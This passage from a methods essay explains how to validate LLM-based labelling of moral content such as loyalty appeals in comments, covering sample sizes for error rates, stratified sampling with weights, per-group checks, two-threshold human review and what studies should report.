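For an FNR near 30% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is about 320. If 10.6% of the comments express loyalty, a random sample must contain about 3,000 comments to include that many loyalty comments. For a label with 5% prevalence, it must contain about 6,500.

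A sample of 500 comments, which many researchers would consider generous, would include only about 53 that express loyalty, giving a margin of error of 12 points. The FPR is much easier to estimate because about 2,700 of the 3,000 comments would not express loyalty, which is enough to measure an FPR of 9% to within about one point.

Researchers should choose the prompt and threshold on one sample and measure the error rates on another. If they compare 20 prompts on the same 500 comments, the best prompt's lead will usually be partly luck, so its measured error rates will be too low.

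### Labelling some texts more often than others

Random sampling wastes effort when a label is rare, because most of the sampled texts are negative. A stratified sample divides the collection into groups, such as flagged and unflagged comments, and draws a chosen number from each. With the simple prompt, Sonnet flags 12.5% of the comments in the collection, and 35% of those express loyalty, compared with 7% of the unflagged comments.

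Suppose the researcher has people label 600 flagged and 1,400 unflagged comments. They would find loyalty in about 211 of the flagged comments and 99 of the unflagged ones. Dividing 99 by the total of 310 gives an FNR of 32%, which is far too low because flagged comments are over-represented. To correct this, the researcher weights each comment by its group's share of the collection divided by its share of the sample. The weights are 0.42 for flagged comments and 1.25 for unflagged ones, and the FNR becomes

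99 × 1.25 / (99 × 1.25 + 211 × 0.42) = 58%

which matches the true rate. The margin is about 5 points, the same as for a random sample of about 3,100 comments, so the researcher saves more than a third of the labelling.

If scores are available, the researcher can divide the texts into several score bands and label more texts near the threshold. Every band needs some labels, including the lowest, because checking only flagged texts measures precision but doesn't measure how many texts the model missed.

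### Checks by group

An average error rate can hide large differences between the groups a study compares. Tonneau and colleagues found that hate speech classifiers did particularly badly in non-European languages, and worse in English than in several other European languages. A researcher who compares countries or forums therefore needs a separate error rate for each one.

This check can be expensive. In an earlier example, false positive rates of 19.5% in one forum and 22.5% in another were enough to create a false difference in loyalty. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap in error rates, a researcher would need labels for about 2,900 comments without loyalty from each forum. A researcher who can't afford that many can still calculate how large a gap in error rates would explain the finding, and tell readers whether the check they ran could have ruled out a gap that large.

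A check should also distinguish a poor model from an unclear definition. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose asking two people who did not help create the reference labels to label text using the model's instructions. If they miss as many appeals to loyalty as the model does, a better model may not help, and the researcher should first check the definition and the reference labels. If they miss far fewer, the model is the problem. Xu and colleagues tested the idea on four educational tasks, not on moral text.

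### Sending uncertain cases to people

A system with a single threshold has to decide every text itself. With two, it answers yes above the upper threshold and no below the lower one, and people decide the cases in between. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) notes that if the reviewers make no mistakes, false positives occur only above the upper threshold and false negatives only below the lower one.

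*Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) proves that this arrangement is the cheapest for calibrated scores when each review has a fixed cost and reviewers make no errors. The thresholds follow from comparing the cost of a review with the expected cost of each automatic answer:

lower threshold = cost of a review / cost of a miss

upper threshold = 1 − cost of a review / cost of a false alarm

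If a miss counts as a loss of 4, a false alarm as 1 and a human review as 0.25, people should review the texts that score between 6% and 75%. If a review counts as a loss of 0.8 or more, no range of scores is left for human review, and the system should decide every text itself.

*Beyond Human Judgment* estimates that the average person coding Reddit comments misses 52% of those that express loyalty and wrongly marks 5% of the others. If a comment has a 50% chance of expressing loyalty, flagging it automatically has an expected loss of 0.5. Sending it to one such coder has an expected loss of about 1.3, because the coder would often overrule a correct flag. Human review helps only if it is more accurate than this, for example because several people or an expert read each text.

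Review can also require many people. According to *HateDay* (2024), an earlier analysis of tweets from the same day in 2022, people would have to read at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. Reading 1% would catch only 20% to 40% in most languages. Tonneau and colleagues also ranked tweets by early engagement, so that moderators would read widely seen posts first. In that simulation, preventing 80% of the exposure to hate in English would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's global revenue.

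*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, February 2026) sends easy items to a fast model, harder ones to a slower reasoning model, and the most uncertain to a person. To set the two thresholds between these groups, it has people label a random part of a calibration sample and estimates the total error rate for many pairs of thresholds. It adds a safety margin to each estimate and chooses the cheapest pair whose estimate stays below the user's error limit. On a set of maths problems, this cut the cost of labelling by 79% compared with using only people, and kept the error rate below 5%.

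HyPAC limits the total error rate, but moral labels need a stricter guarantee. Loyalty appears in 10.6% of comments, so a system could miss 47% of those comments and still have a total error rate of 5%. Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in 15 datasets on subjects such as fraud and disease. They tested a method that lists every label it can't rule out, with a guarantee that the list will include the right one in a set share of cases, such as 90%. The guarantee held overall, but for the rare class the list sometimes included the right label in under 1% of cases. Setting a separate cut-off for each class raised the rare class's rate by 62 percentage points on average.

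*When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* limits the two errors separately. The system may let through at most 5% of hateful posts and automatically flag at most 10% of harmless ones. The researchers choose the pair of thresholds that meets both limits with the least human review. A user could add separate limits on FPR and FNR to HyPAC, but would need enough labelled positives to estimate FNR.

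### What a study should report

Several checklists already exist. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reproduces GUIDE-LLM, a behavioural science checklist under which researchers should describe each use of an LLM separately. Publishing a checklist may not change much by itself. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) found no evidence that a 2022 checklist for language-processing papers had immediately and substantially improved the reporting of human annotation.

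For a study that relies on moral labels, readers need the following:

- The exact model version, the dates of use, the full prompt and the settings. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that companies may change a model without notice or withdraw it, so researchers should also keep the model's original answers.
- The definition of each label, who the human annotators were, how far they agreed, and the rule that turned their answers into reference labels.
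- How the researchers chose the operating point, including the cost ratio or the limit on errors, and how many prompts, models and thresholds they tried.
- The numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives for each label and each group compared, all at the threshold used in the study. Readers can calculate any of the usual metrics from these four numbers.
- How the researchers drew the validation sample, any weights they applied, and confidence intervals for the error rates.
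- The number of refusals and unusable answers, and how the researchers counted them.
- The main result before and after any statistical correction, and at one stricter and one more lenient operating point.
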